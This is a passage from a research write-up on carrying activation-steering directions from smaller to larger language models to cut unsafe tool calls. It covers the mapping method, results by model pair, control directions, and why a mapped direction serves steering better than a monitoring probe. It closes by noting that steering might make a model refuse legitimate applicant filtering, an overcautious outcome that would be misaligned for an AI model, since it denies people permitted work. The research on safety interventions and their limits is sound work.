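2. Within each language, they averaged $(z_i - \bar z)\,a_i$, where $\bar z$ is the mean share. The sum over languages gave the direction that goes with unsafe calls.
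3. They fitted a map from the small model to a larger one on 1,024 harmless requests. The map kept 256 principal components on each side and joined them by ridge regression.
4. They mapped the direction and subtracted it from the larger model's activations.

The map could have lost the unsafe direction at the third stage. The 256 components kept 24% of the direction's squared length in Qwen, 59% in Ministral and 42% in Llama. Qwen's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction would keep about 6%. Harmless requests therefore vary along part of the unsafe direction, but Qwen still lost most of it before the regression began.

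The researchers excluded harmful requests only when fitting the map. Harmful scenarios run on the larger model helped them choose the layer and strength of the intervention, which would not have been possible for an engineer with no examples of the dangerous case.

#### Results by model pair

The main test used 40 new scenarios, again in five languages with four responses each, and a system prompt without a safety instruction. To measure unwanted side effects, Bonás and colleagues gave the models 914 ordinary tasks that require tools.

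The steering direction transferred from Ministral's 8-billion-parameter model to its 14-billion-parameter model reduced unsafe calls from 18.6% to 10.9% of responses and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 0.77 percentage points. The direction transferred from Llama's 8-billion model to its 70-billion model reduced unsafe calls from 48.4% to 13.0%, with no net change in accuracy on ordinary tasks. The larger Qwen model made no eligible calls in the scenarios used to set the steering strength, so the researchers selected no intervention and there was no effect to measure. The paper also reports a 21.95-point reduction on Arabic prompts, but this came from steering a model with its own activations, so it is evidence of transfer between languages, not between models.

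The map's accuracy did not predict how many unsafe calls the direction removed. For Ministral, the map's normalised squared error on held-out harmless requests was 0.25, and the direction removed about 41% of unsafe calls. For Llama, the error was higher, at 0.60, but the direction removed about 73%.

Bonás and colleagues also fitted directions on the larger models themselves and tested several controls at the same strength. The table gives changes in percentage points.

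| Direction subtracted | Ministral 14B, unsafe calls | Ministral 14B, ordinary tasks | Llama 70B, unsafe calls | Llama 70B, ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried from the smaller model | −7.65 | −0.77 | −35.15 | 0.00 |
| Fitted on the larger model | −10.54 | −3.39 | −29.92 | +0.44 |
| Fitted to any tool call, safe or not | −10.29 | −3.17 | −28.41 | +0.44 |
| Fitted to shuffled labels | +6.78 | +0.11 | −17.55 | +0.33 |
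| Random (three tries) | −0.50 to +1.63 | −0.55 to −0.11 | −1.01 to +0.76 | −0.11 to +0.11 |

The carried direction performed about as well as the native one. In Llama it was slightly better, though the adjusted confidence interval for the difference, 0.08 to 12.40 points, only just excludes zero. In Ministral, which direction did better depends on the steering strength. At equal strength, the native direction removed more unsafe calls but also reduced accuracy more. The selection procedure chose a weaker setting for the native direction, which reduced unsafe calls by only 2.76 points.

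The controls make it less clear what the map transferred. In the small models, the direction for unsafe calls was almost identical to the one for making any tool call, with cosine similarities between 0.995 and 0.9997. Both came from the same harmful requests, so they may not match the direction for tool use in general. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, which suggests that the intervention did not simply stop the models from using tools. But the experiment can't separate harmfulness from readiness to act on these requests, much as the earlier comparison of toxic and non-toxic models couldn't isolate toxicity. In Llama, a direction fitted to shuffled labels produced half the reduction, so a large effect doesn't require a direction that correctly separates unsafe calls from safe ones.

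The distinction between the two was also uncertain. Two other language models judged all 952 candidate calls from the larger Llama and disagreed on 59% of them. The reduction ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points depending on the judge, but the proportional reduction was more stable, at 68–73%.

### Why steering demands less of a map than a monitor

Let $u$ be the direction that controls a behaviour, and suppose the map returns

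$$w = 0.5\,u + 0.87\,v,$$

where $v$ is an unrelated direction at right angles to $u$. The cosine similarity between $w$ and $u$ is 0.5, about the same as between Qwen's direction and the part of it that survived compression. Subtracting $w$ moves the activations half as far along $u$ as subtracting $u$ would. An experimenter who tunes the strength on the receiver will double it, and if later layers ignore $v$, the steering works as well as before.

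Now use $w$ as a probe. Suppose $u \cdot a$ is exactly 1 in dangerous cases and 0 in safe ones, so a probe along $u$ has an AUROC of 1. Suppose also that $v \cdot a$ varies from case to case, independently of danger, following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The carried probe computes

$$w \cdot a = 0.5\,(u\cdot a) + 0.87\,(v \cdot a),$$

and its AUROC is only 0.66. Doubling $w$ doubles the signal and the noise together, so no choice of strength repairs it.

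Steering also tolerates more error because it leaves the receiver's own activations in place. Zhang and Xin found that fully replacing a model's activations with mapped ones destroyed its answers, but adding a small amount of the mapped activations left accuracy almost unchanged, at 9.3%. This is a weak test because the starting accuracy was so low, but it is consistent with the general point that an added vector can be mostly wrong and do little harm.

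Finally, steering can lower the average rate of a behaviour without distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones. One of the PRISM scenarios asks a model to exclude job applicants who went to public schools or live in low-income neighbourhoods. A request to exclude applicants who lack a legally required licence might use the same tool in the same way. A direction that made the model reluctant to filter applicants at all would reduce unsafe calls and might barely affect performance on 914 unrelated tasks. Running both requests through the steered model would show whether it distinguishes them, because only the first should stop producing a tool call.
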